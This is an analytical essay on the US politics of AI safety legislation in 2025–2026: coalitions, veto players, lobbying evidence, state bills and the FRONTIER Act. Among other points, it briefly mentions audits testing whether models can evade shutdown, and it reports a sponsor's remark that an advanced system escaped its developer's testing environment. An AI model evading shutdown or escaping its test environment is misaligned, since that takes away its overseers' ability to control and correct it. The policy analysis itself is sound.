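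Small differences in partners' loyalty add up over time. Suppose a bill needs all five partners for three years. If each has a 3% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, the chance that all five stay is 63%. If each has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that all five stay is 21%. These rates are invented, but the example suggests that a campaign whose partners agree only on a measure or a word should try to pass its bill quickly, or design the bill to survive the loss of one partner.

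### Five groups and four demands

The table compares five possible partners on four demands. Independent audits are tests of AI models by outsiders. Liability means companies must pay for harm their systems cause. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The entries reflect the public positions of prominent organisations or politicians, who cannot speak for everyone in their row.

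| Group | Independent audits | Liability | Halt to superintelligence | Stronger federal AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | For | Mostly for | Split | Mostly for |
| Child-safety groups | Some for, on harm to children | For | No shared position | No shared position |
| Unions | Some for | Some for | No shared position | No shared position |
| Civil-liberties groups | Some for, on discrimination | Split | Some sceptical | No shared position |
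| Populist conservatives | Some for, with government approval | Some for | Some for | Some for |

Audits have some support in every row of the table. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, agreed on a proposed California ballot measure that included independent audits of risks to children. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has backed a federal bill that would require independent checks for discrimination. On the right, the Humans First letter called for government examination and approval of the most powerful models.

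But these audits test for different things. A team that tests whether a model can evade shutdown will not find out whether the model rejects too many Black applicants for loans. If a bill covers only loss of control, two or three of the five groups may have no reason to work for it. The apparent agreement on audits is therefore partly the kind Critch describes, and a campaign would have to turn it into the kind Sunstein describes by getting each group to accept specific tests.

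Liability has firmer support, including from child-safety groups. SB 1047 would also have let California's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm, and Hawley has sponsored a federal bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin to let people sue over defective AI systems. Civil-liberties groups are harder to win over. Many want people to be able to sue over discrimination, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation has long defended the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what users post, because it expects companies that fear being sued to remove lawful speech. A bill limited to physical harm would ease that worry, but it might leave out conversations that encourage a child to self-harm, which many parents' groups most want to cover.

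The demand to halt superintelligence divides the AI safety movement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Steve Bannon, a MAGA populist, signed the statement, which puts him closer to PauseAI on this demand than some of the safety movement's moderates are. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies how automated systems affect people's rights, says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks "superintelligence" gets too much attention while existing models already need urgent regulation. Building-trades unions would also have reason to worry about losing construction work on data centers.

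Support for a stronger agency depends on the agency. The AI policy groups behind the kill switch bill accept Homeland Security in that role. A civil-liberties group might accept an independent regulator but refuse to give more power to Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body in 2023, but their later testing bill relies on the Energy Department.

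### What would break the agreement

A company could draw one partner away from an alliance by satisfying it separately. The deal between Common Sense Media and OpenAI shows that a children's group can negotiate with a developer on its own. If a developer offered strong protections for minors in return for neutrality on frontier audits, a child-safety group could accept without breaking any promise to its members. Partners with a bigger stake in the audits would be harder to draw away.

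A bill's own preemption clause could do the same damage. The FRONTIER Act leaves state child-safety laws alone, which protects one of the concerns in the table. If negotiators extended its preemption to state rules on workplace software or discrimination, unions and civil-rights groups might have to oppose the bill even though they liked its audits.

Party politics could also split an alliance. *How new issues become polarized* (Schiff, 2025) uses a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how partisanship takes hold in AI policy. Early American AI legislation looked bipartisan, but Schiff asks whether that will last. If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause after the 2026 midterms, populist conservatives could refuse to appear beside their allies even if their own views on superintelligence haven't changed.

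Of the alliance's demands, support for a stronger agency depends the most on who is president. If a Democrat takes office in 2029, the Humans First signatories might become less willing to let the president approve models, while some civil-liberties groups and unions might become more willing.

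## Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

Groups that disagree about what an AI law should contain can still form a blocking coalition, an alliance that agrees only on stopping a proposal. Blocking coalitions won the two most lopsided sets of AI votes in 2025 and 2026, one over state AI laws and the other over data centers. Those victories don't show that a broad alliance could pass a safety law, because passing a law takes much more agreement and many more wins.

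### Agreeing on "no"

Opponents of a proposal need to agree only that it is worse than the present situation. Supporters have to agree on one text.

Suppose 40 senators want strict audits of frontier models, 35 want light disclosure rules that override state laws, and 25 want no federal law. Three quarters of the Senate wants Congress to act, but both bills could still fail. If the 35 prefer no federal law to strict audits, the strict bill loses 60 to 40. If the 40 would rather keep the state laws than accept the light rules, the light bill loses 65 to 35. The 25 senators who want no federal law get their way both times without persuading anyone. A compromise could still pass, but only if enough senators from both larger groups preferred it to current law.

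### Veto players and gates

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the term "veto player" for any person or body that has to agree before a policy can change. The American constitution creates three: the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, reasoned that each will accept only changes it prefers to the status quo, so a law can pass only if all of them prefer it. Fewer laws can pass as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart.

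In a simple example, AI rules range from 0 (none) to 10 (a halt in development), and present law is at 2. The House would like 4, the Senate 6 and the president 3, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. The House will therefore accept anything between 2 and 6, the Senate anything between 2 and 10, and the president anything between 2 and 4. Only rules between 2 and 4 can pass, and making the House or the Senate more supportive of regulation does not raise the upper limit. If the president's ideal is 2 or lower, no stricter law can pass unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

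A real bill faces more than three decisions. A committee has to approve it, the House has to pass it, 60 senators usually have to agree to end debate, the two chambers have to settle on the same text, and the president has to sign it. Suppose a bill has an 80% chance at each of these five steps, and the results are independent. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Its opponents have only a 20% chance of stopping it at any given step, but they block it about two thirds of the time because they need to stop it only once.

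Concentrating effort on one gate also helps opponents much more than supporters. If supporters make one gate certain, the bill's overall chance rises from 33% to 41%. If opponents cut its chance at one gate to 20%, the overall chance drops to 8%. For even odds of passing the bill, supporters would need about an 87% chance at each of the five gates.

The gates are not truly independent, which makes a bill more likely to pass. One party may control several of them, and a popular bill will tend to do well at all of them. In the extreme case, where the same factor decides all five results, the chance of passage stays at 80%. For most bills, the true chance should be somewhere between 80% and the figure for independent gates.

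### What happened to 98 lobbying issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence on how often campaigns for change succeed in Washington. The researchers took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years. The sample was weighted toward issues with more lobbying but still included many that newspapers never covered.

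After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58, but it had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

Opponents united more easily than supporters. On 92 issues, at most one side defended the status quo, while on 22 issues two or more sides wanted different changes. But disagreement among supporters explains only a small part of the stalemate, since three quarters of the issues had just one or two sides in total. Some proposals failed with nobody against them, such as the Pentagon's request to upgrade its Chinook helicopters, which neither the Pentagon nor Congress treated as a priority. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute more of the stalemate to a shortage of attention. A typical two-year Congress receives close to 8,000 bills and enacts about 400.

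This is mildly encouraging for broad coalitions. If quarrels among supporters were the main obstacle, adding partners with different aims would probably make them worse. If the main obstacle is getting busy people to look at a bill, varied partners may help, as Lorenz's findings on committees suggest. But the number of advocates on a side had almost no relation to its success.

Wealth was a surprisingly poor predictor of which side won. The richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers measured wealth, partly because rich groups tend to attract rich opponents and often work with poor groups. Large imbalances were rare, but money seemed to help more when they occurred, especially in defending the status quo. Defenders with far more resources than their opponents won on six of seven issues, while challengers with a similar advantage won change on only five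 of twelve.

These results do not rule out the influence of money. Existing policy reflects what wealthy groups won in the past, so a rich industry can benefit greatly from a stalemate. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a few leading groups may affect which policies pass even if the two sides' total spending cancels out.

The White House's position mattered more. In a statistical model of the same issues, challengers had a 24% chance of winning a change within two years when the administration was not defending the status quo and a 6% chance when it was. The 6% figure rests on few cases, since the administration actively defended existing policy on only 18 issues. The result is still a bad sign for a federal safety bill while the president calls the danger a hoax.

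The choice of partners may also matter. Business interests beat unions on nine of the eleven issues where they took opposite sides, but won nine of sixteen against coalitions that paired citizen groups with unions or professional associations. A few different results would erase this gap because the numbers are so small, but the gap is consistent with unions being more useful to a campaign as part of a mixed alliance.

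A wide blocking coalition can also lose. Unions, environmentalists, farm interests and human-rights groups opposed permanent normal trade relations with China, for largely different reasons. They lost to President Clinton, three former presidents, much of American business and the Republicans in both chambers.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The alliance that beat the federal moratorium in July 2025 was defending the status quo, in which states were free to regulate AI. The proposal began as a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Its sponsors later changed it so that states would have to give up AI rules to receive federal subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure.

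The opponents of the AI moratorium wanted very different things. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a majority of Republican governors in defending their states' authority. Megan Garcia, who has sued a chatbot company over the death of her 14-year-old son, wanted AI companies to answer for the harm they cause. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was especially concerned about children and musicians whose voices AI can copy. A Senate Commerce Committee statement from Maria Cantwell, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents.

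The AI moratorium had powerful supporters, but its opponents still stopped it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers backed it. In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, defenders had an 88% chance of keeping existing policy for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, but only a 29% chance when it was. By that standard, the moratorium was harder to block than most proposals.

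The 99 to 1 margin still exaggerates how firmly the Senate opposed the moratorium. Over the weekend before the vote, Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not withdrawn. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived hours before the vote. Once the deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. Other senators may have done the same because they expected it to fail anyway.

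The failed deal also showed a weakness of wide alliances. Its exemptions offered children's advocates and musicians part of what they wanted, but Brown and O'Brien's description suggests the exemptions would have done little for a state that wanted to regulate frontier models. If Blackburn had accepted, safety campaigners could have lost while two of their allies' causes gained protection.

### The data center votes

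Many of the 41 local measures of November 2026 did create new rules. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio communities banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright. In Illinois, some communities backed moratoriums or restrictions, though some of the questions were only advisory. According to Gage, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

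But these measures needed only a majority of local voters on a single day. The question was also simple enough for people with different motives to give the same answer. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also lists pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years. A voter could support a ban for any of these reasons without having an opinion on whether companies should test models for loss of control.

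The votes also left companies free to build in the next county. Enough local bans could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer or more expensive, but 40 communities are few in a country where Ohio alone has more than 200 operating data centers. A poll a month earlier found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, so a statewide ban might be possible. It would still restrict only construction, and companies could run their most capable models elsewhere.

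### Four attempts to make rules

State legislatures offer a better test because supporters there had to write bills that imposed duties on AI companies and get a governor to sign them. Three of the four bills below concern catastrophic risk. The fourth, Colorado's, is mainly about discrimination, and it shows what can happen to a law that covers far more businesses.

| Law | Who had duties | Main duties | Result |
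|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models | Safety plans, shutdown capability, yearly outside audits, liability to state lawsuits | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Governor signed it in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Governor signed it in 2025 after winning changes |
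| Colorado AI Act | Developers and users of AI for decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Care to prevent discrimination, impact assessments, notices to consumers | Governor signed it in 2024; the state replaced it in 2026 |

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 make the most useful comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the advocacy groups Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's compulsory audits, its shutdown requirement and the attorney general's power to sue over catastrophic harm.

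Narrow scope cannot explain why one bill succeeded and the other failed, because both dealt with catastrophic risk from the largest models. Broad scope may help to explain what happened to Colorado's law, which affected employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals as well as AI developers, so many more organisations had a reason to fight it. The governor signed it with reservations, and legislators postponed it. Colorado then replaced it in May 2026 (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*), before its main duties had taken effect.

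A law usually becomes easier to defend once it is the status quo, but it may still be vulnerable if nobody has had to obey it yet, because few people rely on it. Something similar happened to the Clinton administration's workplace injury rules, one of the issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample. The administration issued them after the November 2000 election, and the next Congress revoked them before they took effect.

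Weaker duties fit the pattern better. SB 53 asked much less of companies than SB 1047 did. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul won amendments that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Tsebelis argues that whoever can make a "take it or leave it" offer to the other veto players has great influence over the result. Hochul could in effect do this by threatening a veto, and the legislature accepted a weaker law.

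The effect of industry consent is harder to separate from that of weak duties, since companies object less to a bill that requires less of them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, even though Anthropic had told him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law although trade groups and investors kept opposing them, so a bill evidently doesn't need the whole industry's approval. It may be enough that the largest developers don't unite against it.

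Four laws are too few to show which of these explanations is right, and the politics of AI changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026. The most likely explanation is that weaker duties reduced opposition and made it easier for the governors to sign. There is little evidence that a broader coalition made the difference in California, because much the same alliance backed both the stronger bill, which failed, and the weaker one, which became law.

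### Why a blocking victory overstates an alliance's strength

Suppose ten groups have just defeated a proposal together, and each has an independent 70% chance of supporting a safety bill. On average, seven would support it, but the chance that all ten would is under 3%. Although the alliance united to defeat the proposal, it would almost certainly split over the bill.

Some former allies may lead the opposition. The Republican governors fought the moratorium to keep power over AI in their states, which gives them a reason to fight the FRONTIER Act's three-year override of state laws too. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Safety campaigners who decide that strong federal audits are worth a temporary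 override could find the governors and EPIC opposing them.

Leicht makes the same point with Britain's campaign to leave the European Union. The campaign united people with many different complaints behind one policy, but they could not easily have moved together to another issue. As evidence, Leicht cites the UK Independence Party's poor performance after the 2016 referendum, though the governing Conservatives had adopted the party's main policy, which could also explain that performance. The example still fairly describes the difficulty facing AI campaigners, who would need an alliance formed to reject one federal bill to campaign for another full of technical duties.

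### What blocking can achieve

Blocking the ten-year moratorium also helped states make safety law. Newsom signed California's SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. Had the moratorium passed, both states might have had to choose between enforcing these laws and receiving federal money.

We can measure the value of such a victory on the same scale as that of a new law. Suppose that state laws provide a tenth of the wanted risk reduction, that the moratorium would have cancelled all of it, and that the moratorium had a 50% chance of passing without the campaign against it. Stopping it was then worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the wanted reduction, the same as a 10% chance of passing a federal law that provides half of that reduction. Safety groups can claim only part of that 0.05, because the governors, attorneys general and parents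 would have fought the moratorium without them.

Blocking a bill can also build working relationships. People who have shared vote counts and drafted letters together know whom to call next time, and such contacts seem to matter more than shared beliefs while a policy field is new. Campaigns also last long enough for those contacts to be useful. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbying lasted at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues they studied. On ten issues, nothing had changed after two years, but there had been significant change by the end of the fourth. This supports keeping an alliance together, but it doesn't show that allies who fought a bill will later agree on a better one.

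A defensive alliance can stop each attempt at preemption at a single gate, but it has to stop every attempt, because supporters need to succeed only once. Republicans were promoting preemption again in November 2025, less than five months after the 99 to 1 vote (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Even if each attempt had a 10% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the defenders would have only a 59% chance of stopping five in a row.

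Safety campaigners therefore have good reason to stay on good terms with governors, privacy groups and parents' organisations, even if those groups never support a federal audit law. Doing so will be hardest if Congress offers strong rules on frontier models in exchange for overriding state laws.

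## Putting catastrophic-risk rules in a bill with other AI harms

Bundling means putting provisions on different subjects into one bill so that they pass or fail together. One example would be offering strong federal rules on frontier models in exchange for preemption, which overrides state laws. Bundling can help a proposal with too few supporters pass, because each part brings some votes, but it can also defeat the proposal if one part drives too many votes away. Members of Congress and the White House tried at least four combinations of AI rules in 2026, and all four included preemption.

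### Two losing bills that pass together

A hypothetical legislature has three blocs of equal size, so any two make a majority. One cares most about catastrophic risk, one about children, and one about keeping companies free of regulation. The table gives invented values for how much better or worse off each bloc would be than under present law. Each bloc votes for anything that leaves it better off.

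| Bill | Catastrophic-risk bloc | Child-safety bloc | Pro-industry bloc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of frontier models | +5 | −1 | −2 | Fails |
| Child-safety rules | −1 | +5 | −2 | Fails |
| Preemption | −5 | −5 | +6 | Fails |
| Audits and child-safety rules | +4 | +4 | −4 | Passes |
| All three | −1 | −1 | +2 | Fails |

In separate votes, audits and child-safety rules each lose by two blocs to one. If the bloc that wants audits and the bloc that wants child-safety rules vote for both measures, both pass, and each bloc gains 5 from its own measure and loses 1 from its partner's. Political scientists call this vote trading, or logrolling. It works here because each bloc strongly wants its own measure and only slightly dislikes the other. If the child-safety bloc lost 6 from audits, it would have no reason to trade.

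Adding preemption wins over the pro-industry bloc but loses the other two. A milder preemption clause might keep all three. The other two blocs are each 4 ahead before preemption is added, so if the clause set each of them back by 3 and was still worth 6 to the pro-industry bloc, all three would gain and the package would pass unanimously. How much state law a clause overrides can matter as much as whether the bill includes one.

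Even the successful trade can be undone by an amendment. Suppose someone moves to strike the audits from the package. The child-safety bloc would rather have its own rules alone (+5) than the package (+4), and the pro-industry bloc would rather lose 2 than 4, so the amendment passes. The child-safety rules then face a final vote alone and fail, which leaves present law in place even though a majority prefers the original package. *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (Koehler, 1975) proved that, in general, the preferences that make vote trading possible also produce majority cycles, in which each option loses to another, as happens here.

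Child-safety legislators who anticipate the final vote will oppose the amendment, and a rule against amendments would also protect the deal. Partners who trade votes on separate bills have less protection, because the partner whose bill passes first can then break its promise.

### When every trade pays and everyone loses

The pro-industry bloc lost 4 from a deal it had no part in. William Riker, who proposed the size principle, later studied such losses with the political scientist Steven Brams. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), they showed that each trade can benefit the people who make it while all the trades together leave every member of the legislature worse off.

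Suppose, for example, that each pair of the three blocs has two bills, one sponsored by each partner. When a bill passes, its sponsor gains 5, the partner loses 1 and the third bloc loses 5. None of the six bills would pass without a trade. If two blocs trade votes, both of their bills pass, so each gains 4 and the third bloc loses 10. If all three pairs trade, each bloc gains 4 twice and loses 10 once, which leaves it 2 worse off than if no one had traded.

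Refusing to trade doesn't help, because the other two blocs would still make their deal, and the one that refused would lose 10 and gain nothing. All three would do better under a binding agreement not to trade, but any two of them could gain by breaking it. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can arise even under a unanimity rule.

Each of the six bills in this example gives the three blocs a total loss of 1 (5 − 1 − 5 = −1), whereas the audits and the child-safety rules each produce a total gain of 2. Trades among bills with a total gain can hurt somebody, but they can't leave everyone worse off. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably good for society and that systematic trading was the danger. A single AI package is closer to occasional trading, so the paradox is not much of an argument against it, but it is a better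 argument for checking whether each part of the package is worth having, including for people outside the deal.

### What Congress does with very large bills

Congress bundles on a much larger scale in omnibus bills. The political scientist Glen Krutz, who wrote *Hitching a Ride* (2001) about them, counted a major bill as an omnibus if it was unusually long and covered at least three broad policy areas or ten narrower ones. Such a bill typically has a core with wide support, and party leaders add measures that would struggle to pass alone. The president must sign or veto the whole bill, so it can also include provisions that the president would reject separately. Krutz found that omnibus bills helped Congress get around gridlock and pass more major legislation.

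Leaders choose what to attach to a large bill, and they have good reason to leave out anything that could endanger the bill's core. A high survival rate among attached measures would therefore give safety campaigners looking for a bill to join little evidence about the chances of a measure that leaders consider dangerous.

Supporters of preemption have already tried this. They put the 2025 moratorium into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. A similar clause then came up for the annual defense bill. According to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), Congress dropped that clause too, after objections from state legislators, attorneys general and the public. Both bills then passed without the clauses, which shows that a popular bill can carry a controversial clause only while removing the clause is harder than keeping it.

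### Four combinations in 2026

The four federal attempts differed in how many subjects they covered and whether they dealt with catastrophic risk at all.

| Proposal | Catastrophic-risk rules | Other main contents | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports | Three-year override of state laws; workforce, education, cybersecurity and more | Discussion draft; its sponsors reworked part of it as the FRONTIER Act |
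| White House and Blackburn package (June) | None among the reported terms | Three-year override; children's online safety, protection of people's likenesses, age checks | Under negotiation on June 10 |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Revised version of the June rules | Narrower override | Before two House committees; no further action by September 9 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks (September) | Duty to prevent catastrophes, power to block unsafe models | Override of state laws | Stalled by September 29, with no committee action before the election |

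The FRONTIER Act expires if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but they would have to restart the legislative process.

### The 269-page draft

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. According to Roll Call, its catastrophic-risk rules applied to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to publish how they judged whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, defined in the draft as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They would also have to explain how they protected unpublished model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and handled models that might get around human oversight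 inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

Outside auditors would check the companies' work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Much of the draft covered other subjects. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft included provisions from existing bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblowers and data centers' energy efficiency. A new research hub would study AI's effect on employment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists AI literacy and international standards. The draft also extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. That extension was routine and could have formed the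 core of an omnibus bill, but political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were already holding it up.

The most controversial clause would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. A question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed state laws the clause would override, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would help enforce the new federal version.

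### Who objected, and to what

The heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union immediately rejected the draft in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, saying "Hard no" and calling it a giveaway to the AI industry. The draft's workforce provisions evidently did not win their support. Training programmes and a research hub cost employers very little, and unions could reasonably think them poor compensation for losing state laws that protect workers.

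On June 18 more than 130 signatories, including unions, consumer advocates, parents' groups and musicians, sent congressional leaders a letter, which Demand Progress published. They called several parts of the draft worthwhile, including federal standards, workforce training and transparency from the largest developers. But they objected that Congress could pass those parts at any time and "should not have to buy them" with a ban on state regulation.

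The letter also disputed the line between developing a model and using it. If a state forbids AI systems from explaining how to build a biological weapon, the developer has to train the model not to, and training is development. A company could therefore challenge almost any state rule about a model's behaviour as a rule about development. Even if the company eventually lost, a state attorney general with a small budget might not risk years of litigation. On this reading, the three-year override would have harmed child-safety and civil-rights groups far more than its wording suggests.

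Others objected too. NetChoice, an industry group, feared that audits would expose trade secrets. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter". State lawmakers opposed it in a letter to Congress that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted online. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that groups in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts, asked her to reconsider.

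The leaders of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy also opposed the draft on the day of its release. Their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Legis1 reported that Ted Lieu, one of the three co-chairs, later complained that "there's a lot of issues it does not cover". This complaint is awkward for anyone who hopes to win votes by adding subjects, because a 269-page bill that covers jobs, schools and fraud invites people to ask why it doesn't cover something else. Sponsors of a bill about frontier models alone can more easily avoid that question.

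The safety community was divided. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control and supported its outside audits, but he opposed the override, and the Alliance signed the June 18 letter. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

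### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They built the bill from the parts of the draft that dealt with the Commerce Department, narrowed the override, and revised the rules on audits and incident reports. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive the reports.

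The smaller bill had procedural advantages. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. A bill that also gave duties to the Department of Homeland Security and changed education policy would probably have gone to more committees, giving opponents more chances to delay it.

Some critics came to support the FRONTIER Act. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though with flaws to fix. Nathan Calvin of Encode considered it meaningfully better than the draft. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), who had concerns in June, praised its narrower preemption and strong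 auditing provisions. Anton Leicht, the critic of donor-funded movements, thought the bill "actually worth going for".

These supporters include people from the right and the centre, such as Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, but nearly all of them work on AI policy for a living, so "broad coalition" overstates their range. The collection quotes no union or consumer group. The changes improved the bill's standing among specialists, but there is little sign that they won over the organisations that had led the opposition.

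ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed some revisions but objected that the bill's override of some state rules would take effect immediately, while the market of outside auditors would take years to set up. In between, developers could be free of those rules and not yet subject to working federal audits. AVERI, which supported the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Sponsors who expect the federal system to work would give up little by adding such a clause.

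ARI also said that the override had no expiry date, so states would lose this power permanently, but an October article by Shakeel Hashim described the override as lasting three years. The duration greatly affects how much protection would be lost. Suppose the June version would have removed state protections worth 3 units a year for three years, or 9 in total, and the narrower July version removes protections worth 1 unit a year. If the July override also ended after three years, it would remove 3 units in total. With no end date, it would remove more than the June version after nine years.

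Dropping the other subjects may also have had a downside. The June draft included whistleblower protections, but ARI complained that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee may be the first person outside management to learn that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, so this omission weakens a law on catastrophic risk. A provision can seem extraneous because it belongs to another committee and still be important to the bill's main purpose.

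### Why the two versions are not a controlled test

The FRONTIER Act got a warmer reception than the broader June version, but its narrower scope may not be the only reason, because its sponsors also changed its override and its audit rules. They had released the June version specifically to collect criticism, so its cooler reception does not show that it failed. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats behind both, said he had supported the first draft so that they could develop a better bill.

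Circumstances also changed during those seven weeks. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed out in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. People might have responded more favorably to the June draft if they had first read it then.

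There is even less evidence on votes. Neither version came to a vote in the summer. The smaller bill began with the same six sponsors as the larger one and still had only those six in early September. If removing the extra subjects had made the bill much easier to support, a few more members might have signed on by then, although Congress was away for much of August.

The critics' own explanations suggest that preemption was their main objection in June. The signatories of the June 18 letter liked the workforce and literacy provisions, so they can't have wanted those deleted. Some of them also supported rules on frontier models. On September 16, several, including Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Alliance for Secure AI, signed a letter asking the Senate for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed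 (ARI, 2026).

That second letter is an example of broad membership with narrow demands. Groups concerned with children, consumers and corruption signed a request about catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risk. The letter said that chatbot rules for children and protection for whistleblowers also deserved attention, but did not include them in its minimum demands. So at least some groups will support catastrophic-risk rules even if the bill has no chapter on their own issues, provided it doesn't take away state laws they value. But signing a letter is much easier than lobbying for a bill, and this one was addressed to a Senate that had not yet produced a text.

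A better test would compare two bills with the same audits and the same override, only one of which has the chapters on jobs and schools, but Congress has not had two such bills before it.

### Child safety in exchange for preemption

In June the White House was also discussing with senators a package whose reported terms included no catastrophic-risk rules. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the package would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect minors on internet platforms; the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and appearance; and an age-verification requirement. Marsha Blackburn, who had withdrawn from a similar compromise with Ted Cruz in 2025, was leading the drafting. Free-speech groups objected to the package.

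According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted to leave states their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and their control over where companies build data centers. But it said states should not regulate AI development, the area where state laws on catastrophic risk apply. It considered AI development an inherently interstate matter with consequences for national security.

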